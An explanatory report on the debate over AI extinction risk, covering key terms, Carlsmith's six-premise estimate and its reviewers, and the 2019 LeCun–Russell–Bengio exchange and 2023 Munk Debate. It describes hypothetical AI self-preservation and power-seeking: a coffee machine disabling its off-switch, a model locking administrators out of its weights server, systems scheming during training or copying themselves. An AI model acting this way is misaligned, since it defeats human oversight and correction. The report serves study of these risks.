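# Extinction risk from AI: what informed critics and the concerned disagree about

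## The argument, the terms and the positions

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause the death of all humans. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised early versions of the worry. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Field 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Specialists disagree widely about how large the risk is. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99% (Axios 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning and the founder of AMI Labs, considers every such number a wild guess and thinks the event is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

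In this report, *the concerned* are people who think the risk of extinction from AI is large enough to require action now. *Critics* are people who know the argument for that risk but reject it, think extinction very unlikely, or think the argument's framing is mistaken.

### The argument in four steps

1. Developers build AI systems much more capable than human beings.
2. These systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
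3. The systems prevail over human attempts to stop or correct them.
4. Humanity dies as a result.

Other writers divide the argument differently. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses three parts: superhuman systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and such systems could take control of the future from humans. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, discusses a version with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, uses six premises and gives each a probability. The four-step form has one advantage over the shorter ones, which is that it separates losing control from dying. Some people accept that humans might lose control but doubt that everyone would die.

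Good argued in 1965 that machines could far surpass people because a system able to improve its own intelligence would get better at making the next improvement, and so on. This *intelligence explosion* could quickly lead to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument for extinction risk does not depend on such an explosion, though. Grace's outline also allows for systems that gather power and resources gradually.

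The case for unintended goals starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, describes an experiment with a similar result, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that the answers were right but did not make the answers right more often. Grace, who sets out objections to the argument, doubts that imperfect goals must be disastrous. People differ in their values too, and a system that learned human values as well as image generators have learned human faces might come close enough to avoid disaster, though nobody knows how close it would need to be.

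The concerned argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, and that a much more intelligent system would foresee and counter what people tried. Grace replies that human power comes mostly from pooled knowledge and coordination. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and adding one more brilliant physicist to the hundred thousand people on the Manhattan Project did not drastically shorten the work. But she guesses that AI systems would draw on shared knowledge, and coordinate with each other, better than humans do. That weakens her objection to the argument as a whole, though it keeps some force against a sudden takeover by one machine. Much also depends on where people deploy these systems, since a customer-service chatbot has few opportunities to cause harm, while a system with access to cloud computing could try to copy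 itself.

Death might then follow quickly, through weapons or technologies that people could not counter, or slowly, as machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. AI could also cause extinction without the four steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rogue AI from accidents and from misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen. In cases of misuse, the AI may do exactly what its users ask.

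### The vocabulary

*Extinction* is the death of all human beings. An engineered plague that killed nine people in ten would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports a warning about AI that also falls short of extinction. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that humans would lose control of a superintelligence built without better safeguards, and that "most people could die".

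*Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if the population grew. Swoboda and colleagues found that both camps use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" almost interchangeably, and they propose reserving "existential" for extinction. Philosophers generally use the word in the wider sense, and so do many of the concerned.

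*Loss of control* means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. If AI systems ran a country's power grid and every attempt to replace them failed, the country would have lost control of its grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds the condition that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A firm that could not stop a runaway program for one afternoon might meet the European wording but fall far short of the report's. Experts also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that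 they stop exercising control.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's behaviour is best explained by its choosing actions to bring about certain outcomes. Grace imagines a series of increasingly goal-directed thermostats. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, while the most extreme would rebuild the house, buy research and found a mining empire to hold the room at 68 degrees. An ideal agent of this extreme kind is called a utility maximiser, and it always takes the action that scores best by a fixed measure of outcomes. Much of the argument for extinction risk relies on systems near this extreme,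 but much of the commercial demand may be for moderately goal-directed systems, such as one that tidies a house reliably but never looks for new ways to make houses tidy.

Researchers have tried to define goal-directedness precisely in at least two ways. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) measures it relative to a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. A decision is goal-directed towards that function to the extent that we can predict it by assuming the system is optimising the function. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores zero. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a system uses the abilities it has. Zero means random performance and one means full use, so a system that is bad at building block towers can still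 score one if it builds them as well as it can. A claim that AI systems are, or are not, becoming more goal-directed could therefore be true on one measure and false on the other.

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of a superintelligence whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and he leaves open whether a fully *rational* being would have to care about morality. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not which goals developers are likely to produce, so a critic can accept it and still expect AI systems to have decent goals.

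*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share subgoals such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The sand-counter cannot finish counting if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even without a fear of death. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return, which people with very different lives all do to avoid trouble, though nobody has a drive to do it. LeCun debated the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio over whether the claim holds for the machines that people will actually build.

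Finally, *p(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts extinction within ten years at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly". These figures can't be compared directly because they are estimates of different things. "Doom" usually covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating its probability. Sources also report different figures for the same person. Axios reports 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which took its numbers from a campaign group's list, gives about 50% for Hinton and zero for LeCun.

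### Who holds what

| Position | Central claim | Bearing on the four steps | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain doom | If developers build superintelligence, catastrophe is almost sure to follow | All four close to certain | Roman Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Substantial risk | The outcome is uncertain, and the danger is far too high to accept | All four plausible, none assured | Geoffrey Hinton, Evan Hubinger |
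| Slow loss of control | Institutions cease to need people, and people lose influence by degrees | No system has to rebel or win a conflict; death is possible | Jan Kulveit, Atoosa Kasirzadeh |
| AI as a normal technology | AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and people can keep control of it | Little reason to expect machines to prevail | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |
| Rejection of the concepts used | "Intelligence" or "goal" cannot bear the weight that the argument puts on it | Capability and goals poorly defined from the start | Steven Pinker; on goals only, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard |
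| Priority for present harms | Bias, misinformation and lost privacy deserve attention before speculative dangers | The steps are a poor guide to what to do now | Timnit Gebru, Frederike Kaltheuner |

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of control in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot function without human work. AI that does the work better removes the need for people's work and then weakens their deliberate control. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Firms that profit from replacing workers can use the proceeds to influence law and culture, and anyone who refuses to replace workers loses to competitors who do. Kulveit and colleagues count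 permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in itself and think it could plausibly end in extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

LeCun does not fit neatly into the table. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects people to develop safeguards as they go, but his reason is how engineers will design advanced machines, while they emphasise how slowly societies absorb technology. Others belong in several rows. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that the destruction of humanity by AI was "very unlikely and speculative", that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and that the whole subject drew attention away from more important things. The first claim is about probability, the second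 about how intelligence relates to goals, and the third about priorities, and refuting one would not refute the other two.

Opinions still cluster. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI and found two sets of beliefs. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and others overstate the danger. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the literature on safety, and 63% of the sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence. This is weak evidence that doubt comes from ignorance, because only about one in ten of those invited replied, most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship, and people who already worry have more reason to read about the worry.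 The finding also does not apply to critics in the sense above, who know the argument and reject it.

### Forecasts, concepts and values

Informed critics and people concerned about extinction risk disagree partly about what will happen and partly about how to describe it. They have a *forecast disagreement* if they expect different futures but agree beforehand on what a particular observation would show. They have a *conceptual disagreement* if they would accept the same observation and still draw opposite conclusions because they understand a key term differently.

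*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares what LeCun and Yampolskiy said in separate interviews on the same podcast. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, start to modify themselves and cooperate with malevolent people. Both men could agree today that it would count against LeCun's expectation if, within three months, AI systems went from assisting researchers to outperforming every laboratory in the world, while no safeguard worked on the new versions. They therefore have a forecast disagreement about the pace of progress. Ten calm years would support LeCun on pace, but they would not refute Yampolskiy's conclusion that nobody can guarantee safety *permanently*, because no finite period without disaster could. The test therefore has to be applied to each proposition separately.

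One disagreement is conceptual and concerns what it means for an AI to have a goal. Suppose a language model repeatedly removes the administrators' access to the server that holds its weights, the numbers in which its training is stored. On the definition that MacDermott and colleagues propose, the model has the goal of keeping people out to the extent that assuming this goal predicts its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that such a score measures anything objective. In their view, a good fit shows only that a formal model suits the system. They ask whether a mouse wants cheese, this cheese, cheese now, or merely an end to hunger, and they see no general way to choose among descriptions that differ only in detail. The two sides could therefore agree on everything in the server logs and still disagree about whether the language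 model has the goal.

A good reply in defense of measurement is that the administrators are locked out whatever we call the model's behavior, and a hypothesis that predicts the next lockout is useful. Instead of arguing about whether the model "wants" something, the two sides could ask whether it would find a new route if someone blocked the old one, which an experiment could test. Not every dispute about words can be turned into a prediction this easily, but it is worth trying before anyone declares a deadlock.

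*Disagreement about values* is a third kind. Two people may both expect a technology to cure most cancers, put the chance that it causes extinction at 2%, mean the same thing by every word, and still disagree about whether to build it. More evidence about the technology would not settle this, because they disagree about how much risk a benefit can justify and who may accept that risk on behalf of everyone else.

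Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract and compare arguments about AI from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They traced thousands of disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk to the premises behind them. Of these premises, 40.1% were claims about cause and effect, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were claims about present facts and 11.1% were values, which leaves about 4% for definitions. Few guests seem to disagree about whether extinction would be bad.

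The small share for definitions may be unreliable. The method counts a clash only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same proposition, and two people who mean different things by "goal" may not be discussing the same proposition. Speakers also left 39.7% of their definitions unstated, so the language models had to supply them. The sample is also narrow, since it comes from a single podcast that favors technology topics.

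### Stating a position at its strongest

A fair account of any of these positions should be one that its holders would recognise as theirs, and it should not treat the position as refuted because its weakest advocate has lost an argument. The first condition is hard to meet. Swoboda and colleagues rebuild popular objections to the extinction argument as numbered premises, which makes the objections much easier to examine, but they say they care less about matching what any particular critic wrote. A flaw in the rebuilt version may therefore be absent from the critic's own argument.

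Refuting a position's weak advocates does not answer its stronger ones. Of Field's respondents, 35% agreed that people can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly. The concerned can reply that the sand-counter has a reason to stay switched on, but this does not answer Grace, whose doubts are about how strongly real systems will pursue their goals and how much power intelligence alone confers. Likewise, critics who mock the idea of a machine that hates people or lusts after power have not answered Bostrom, who rejects that idea too. His paper opens with a warning against reading human passions into machines, and his sand-counter bears nobody any ill will.

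## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and its reviewers

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gives a probability for each, whereas most people who state a p(doom) give only a single number. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, then asked outside reviewers to do the same, and twelve of them allowed it to publish their answers. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe ranged from more than 77% to about one in five million.

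### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what the system would gain from power over people. Each premise below covers the period up to 2070 and assumes all the earlier premises are true.

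1. *Timelines, 65%.* It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. *Incentives, 80%.* People have strong reasons to build them.
3. *Alignment difficulty, 40%.* It is much harder to build an APS system that would never seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build one that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy.
4. *High-impact failures, 65%.* Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
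5. *Disempowerment, 40%.* This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe, 95%.* That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. This is not a probability of extinction, since no premise requires anyone to die. When one reviewer asked what "disempowerment" covered, Carlsmith said it included futures in which people survive but lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their own goals.

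Much of his optimism comes from his two 40% estimates. On alignment difficulty, he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems before release. A system could pretend to be safe, but only if it had a reason to care about deployment and nobody caught it. On disempowerment, he noted that $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the defeat of all humanity. He also allowed a 20% chance that incentives to build systems that plan in the relevant sense would be weak, because collections of specialised tools might do most of the valuable work instead.

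Carlsmith asked readers to put very little weight on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the resulting probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. On the other hand, he suspected that visions of the future this specific are generally wrong, and he noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

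### Where the reviewers part ways

Six of the twelve reviewers put the overall chance at 2% or lower, and five put it at 9% or higher. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of five of the twelve reviewers. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, and Daniel Kokotajlo later led the scenario *AI 2027*. Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad are philosophers, and Ben Garfinkel studies AI governance. The last two columns show Soares's figure divided by Garfinkel's and by Thorstad's. A premise with a larger ratio contributes more to the gap between their overall estimates.

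| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Kokotajlo | Tarsney | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Soares ÷ Garfinkel | Soares ÷ Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 85% | 77% | 55% | 30% | 75% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 1.3 | 5 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 15% | 0.1% | 6 | 900 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 90% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
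| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 95% | 50% | 30% | 0.5% | 3.2 | 190 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 98% | 80% | 75% | 98% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Product of the six | 5% | 69% | 44% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 170 | 3.1 million |
| Stated overall | 5% | over 77% | 65% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | | |

In both comparisons, the highest and lowest estimates differ most on alignment difficulty and next most on disempowerment. Thorstad gave the timelines premise a higher probability than Carlsmith did, so doubts about whether the technology will arrive don't explain his tiny total. If he had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment and kept his other four answers, his total would have been 0.7% instead of one in five million. He wanted a better positive argument that such systems would seek power, and he doubted that humans would lose power permanently. He remains unconvinced,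 and holds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) that the argument needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which none of the leading defences establishes.

Garfinkel's estimates differ moderately from Soares's on nearly every premise. He most doubted that alignment would be difficult. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he argued that human evolution often rewarded violence and manipulation, whereas people training an AI would almost never do so. For human feedback to turn a harmless assistant into a competent conqueror, trainers would have to keep approving worse and worse behaviour over a long period. Carlsmith replied that he worried more about a system that behaved well only to gain power later. By rewarding its good behaviour, trainers might also strengthen its scheming. That answers Garfinkel's point about visible misbehaviour,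 but someone still has to show that scheming is likely to arise, and Carlsmith was unsure how common it would be.

The disagreement over disempowerment is mostly about warning shots, meaning failures bad enough to alarm everyone but small enough to survive. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, expected few of them. He thought an AI able to do $1 trillion of damage would usually be close to being able to kill everybody, so developers might go straight from harmless systems to lethal ones. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. His example was Covid-19, which cost $10 trillion and still did not lead governments to stop the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller and still provoked a strong reaction. If an AI tried to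 kill everyone and killed 50 million people, he could readily imagine research bans and threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought the scenario was too specific to be likely.

Reviewers paid less attention to the catastrophe premise, though doubt about it accounted for much of Leopold Aschenbrenner's optimism. He gave it a probability of only 50%, because he thought AI systems that humans could not correct would probably have values only subtly different from ours, and perhaps better ones. Tarsney thought that in some of these futures people would have been wrong to refuse to hand over power.

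### How the estimates have aged

Carlsmith finished his report in April 2021, and he and Garfinkel both cited GPT-3 as an example system. Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030. Carlsmith told Soares he would not be very shocked if general AI were five years away, mainly because simply scaling up systems like GPT-3 might work, but that two years was "pushing it".

Progress since then bears most directly on the premises about timelines and incentives. If we set both to 100% and leave the other four unchanged, the total becomes 9.9% for Carlsmith, 8% for Tarsney, 1.7% for Garfinkel and about one in 700,000 for Thorstad. Faster progress alone therefore cannot make the reviewers' estimates converge, though it could do so indirectly if people also learned something from the new systems about how hard alignment is or how governments respond to accidents.

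In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that put his own total above 10%, without giving reasons or new figures for the premises. Given the 9.9% figure, shorter timelines alone could hardly have produced the increase, so he had probably changed his mind about at least one later premise. Disempowerment is a good candidate, because he said in his replies to Soares that he had been thinking about revising that figure. He reasoned that worlds with trillion-dollar failures might also tend to be worlds in which humanity loses control completely. Doubling the figure from 40% to 80% would bring the total to 10.3%, which could explain the increase, though Carlsmith did not give this explanation himself.

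Carlsmith later wrote that arguments for AI risk rarely examine the trade-offs facing an AI that is powerful but not all-powerful when it decides whether to seek more power, and that his own report somewhat shared this fault. An AI that might fail, and might be shut down for trying, could do better by cooperating.

### Multiplying along a chain

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can turn small disagreements about each step into a large one about the total. Suppose one person answers 65% to each of six questions and another answers 30%. Neither has dismissed any step, and their answers to each question differ by a factor of just over two. Yet the first person's total is 0.65⁶ = 7.5% and the second's is 0.30⁶ = 0.07%, about a hundredfold gap. With three questions, the gap would be only about tenfold. If they had instead stated their chances of *avoiding* catastrophe, 92.5% and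 99.93%, they might not have noticed much disagreement.

Soares objected that the method also lowers everyone's total. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will answer near 50% at each step. Multiplied together, six such answers give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. He suspected that Carlsmith's 5% was mostly a product of this habit, which critics of such estimates call the multiple-stage fallacy.

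A conjunction cannot be likelier than any of its parts. If there is only a 65% chance that anyone can build APS systems by 2070, the chance that someone builds them and they disempower humanity cannot exceed 65%. Soares does not dispute this, but he objects to the later probabilities, which are supposed to assume that the earlier premises have come true, something people find hard to do. If several steps share an underlying cause, reaching the fourth step should make the fifth look much more likely than it does now.

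A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world's institutions are hopeless at handling new technology. If they are hopeless, each of six bad steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if they are competent, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6%. But the true chance that all six happen is 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 27%, because the first few bad steps are strong evidence that the institutions are hopeless. That is still lower than the probability of any single step, but it is 17 times the 1.6% estimate.

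Carlsmith knew about this danger. Among the possible biases, he lists the difficulty of imagining earlier premises as true and people's reluctance to give any premise a very high probability. As a check, he rebuilt the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he partly acknowledged, this check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also reversed the premises to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and got 95%.

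That second check did not satisfy Soares, because in the reversed version any one piece of good luck is enough to save humanity. He wanted an argument in which *survival* needs several things to go right. His example required at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a research community that takes the problem seriously and competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, so the same cautious-looking method now makes doom the likely outcome. Carlsmith found the example helpful but pointed out that humanity might not need all three to survive.

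He also thought that some claims really do have many parts, and that multiplying probabilities is reasonable for them. An example is the claim that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought an analyst should divide an argument where it actually divides and, if a hidden cause links the steps, make that cause a separate premise. His candidates for such a cause included a very rapid take-off in AI capability, general civilisational incompetence, and "Eliezer is right about stuff", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky.

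The bias Soares describes is real, but its existence doesn't show how far off any particular estimate is. His own quick answers to the six premises multiply to 69%, compared with 77% for the three-premise version, and he thought both figures somewhat low. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In a comment under the published *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*, he gave the multiple-stage fallacy as his reason for trusting the higher number. The correction raised his estimate by about half. A similar correction would raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to between 7% and 8%. It would make no practical difference to the estimate from Thorstad, who was not hedging near 50% when he answered 0.1%.

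### Forecasts, and what counts as planning

Soares gave the incentives step 100% and Thorstad gave it 20%, and part of that gap may come from the definition of an APS system. Soares considers agentic planning a much weaker condition than he thinks Carlsmith does. He argues that any AI able to design a molecular machine that does a particular job must already be directing its thinking towards an effect in the world, which he counts as planning in pursuit of an objective. If so, an incentive to build very capable AI is almost the same as an incentive to build AI that plans. Carlsmith cares about planning only because it could lead a system to notice that power is useful. He could imagine capable systems that would never notice this, much as a squirrel stores nuts for the winter without considering other ways to survive it. Thorstad had asked for a clearer account of agentic planning.

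Two people can also give the same estimate but mean different things by it. Garfinkel and Carlsmith both put the incentives step at 80%, but Garfinkel thinks of planning as a way to improve behaviour by learning from simulations instead of real experience. He could not see how a simple network that has fixed weights and passes information forward only once could plan. Carlsmith answered that such a network could still predict the results of several actions and choose among them on that basis, which is all he means by planning. They might therefore disagree about whether the same machine was an APS system.

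Garfinkel also distrusted talk of "objectives". He gave the example of a couch potato who considers going to the gym and decides to stay in. The couch potato makes plans and understands how the world works, but we would not expect a small change in his wants to turn him into a conqueror. Carlsmith replied that most couch potatoes would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and that the danger lies in a couch potato with superhuman abilities. But he granted that people who are brilliant at science or engineering can be couch potatoes in many other respects, so it is not hard to imagine making a system more capable without making it much more inclined to seek power.

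The estimates differ most on how difficult alignment is, and this question involves both kinds of disagreement. People can disagree about whether training will remove dangerous behaviour, which is a forecast, and about whether a flawed system has objectives that would make power useful to it, which depends partly on how we describe the flaw. Garfinkel imagined an AI trained never to hurt anyone and never to walk through a fire exit. It learns the first rule thoroughly but applies the second only to the one fire exit it met in training. Its designers did not get what they wanted, but the mistake gives it no reason to seek power. Carlsmith agreed that his framework needed more clarity here, and that it might be better to ask directly whether a system would seek power.

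The timelines premise is a plain forecast once people agree on what an APS system is. The premises about high-impact failures and disempowerment are also forecasts, although the boundary of "disempowerment" is vague. The catastrophe premise is largely a judgement about which futures are worth having. Soares and Carlsmith found a possible test of their disagreement about how competently people would respond to danger. Soares expects people to act at least as recklessly as a developer who catches an AI drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrains it until the plans stop appearing, and carries on. Carlsmith expects much more alarm if the plans are that blatant.

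## LeCun, Russell and Bengio on whether machines would seek power

Garfinkel and Thorstad doubted that training would give AI systems a reason to seek power. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made a broader case in September 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in our own evolution, when clever primates won status and left more offspring. But among other intelligent animals, female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans do not seek dominance at all. In LeCun and Zador's view, AI systems have no instinct to survive because they never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Steven Pinker separates intelligence from dominance in much the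 same way.

The point about evolution may not hold for every kind of AI. If AI systems could copy themselves with small variations, the copies that were hardest to delete would become more common, whatever their designers wanted. The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), think AI capable of evolving might pose risks long before it reached human-level intelligence. But the main objection to LeCun does not depend on evolution.

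### The 2019 exchange

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. A commenter named Elliot Olds wrote that people who worry about AI do not assume it will have an urge to dominate. Olds argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown simply because it could not make money while switched off.

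Stuart Russell then illustrated the point with a toy problem. A machine earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the machine off, and the machine has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the machine's best strategy always includes pressing the button. For example, if fetching the coffee earns 1 and the chance of shutdown is 1%, leaving the person alone gives an expected score of 0.99 and pressing the button gives 1.

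Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun for his response. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He made five points:

1. Once the machine has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself.
2. Only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
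3. Only an incompetent designer would leave no way to add new terms to the objective later, as education and law do for people.
4. Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable. A virus is far less intelligent than a human being and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

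Russell's own example supports the second point. If harming the person lowers the machine's score by more than 0.01 on the same scale, the machine leaves the button alone. The fifth point is weaker. LeCun offered no evidence for it, and an attacker may need only one weakness that the defender has missed.

Zador doubted that killing people would be the best strategy outside the toy problem. People might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, unless the robot was all-powerful, in which case it would have countless gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he had only solved the problem as he had defined it, and that a machine nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Zador's force field does make killing less likely, but people would still have lost control of the machine.

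LeCun compared Russell's machine to a car without brakes, which would kill people, and asked why anyone would build one. Francesca Rossi, another participant, asked the same about machines that do not share our values. Russell answered that people build them all the time, because the standard method in AI is to optimise a fixed objective, and he gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since dropped time spent in the app as a criterion too. He saw this as the ordinary correction of a mistake. Russell thought it proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day.

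Both men were right about Facebook, but its system had no way to resist the change. Russell is concerned about machines that could. A coffee machine will fetch less coffee if someone changes its objective, just as it will if someone shuts it down, so it has the same reason to prevent both. A capable machine might therefore try to block LeCun's third safeguard, the ability to update objectives. When Bengio suggested that AI might one day foil attempts to set its objectives, LeCun said people could build equally powerful AI systems to set them. He compared these to the *discriminator* in some image generators, a second network that evaluates the first one's output. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed one ends up producing only one kind of output.

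LeCun closed by listing what he thought both sides accepted. Nobody can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives, must do so whenever bad effects appear, and should be able to easily correct small faults by interacting with the machine. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify. Bengio was less confident that people would have time for corrections, because more powerful agents can exploit mistakes in their objectives more easily and do more damage before anyone reacts. He also suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not, which is a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

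LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until someone had a design for one, everyone in the debate was "arguing about the sex of angels". That objection is weaker in 2026, when companies sell AI agents that make plans and carry them out over many hours, though this does not show that the agents have dangerous goals.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Bengio took opposite sides again on 22 June 2023, at a public Munk Debate in Toronto on the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published interviews with all four, recorded shortly before the debate.

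Bengio gave a version of Russell's argument and added that an AI that needs to survive may need to control its surroundings, including us, which it might do by pleasing people or fooling them. He did not know when such AI would arrive, but he wanted to start preparing even if it was 30 years away, because governments had spent decades doing little about climate change. Tegmark added that people could lose control slowly, as companies, armies and governments run by people lose out to those run by AI, a process Kulveit and colleagues later described. Tegmark's point is probably the best argument for the motion, because it holds even if LeCun is right that engineers can make docile machines.

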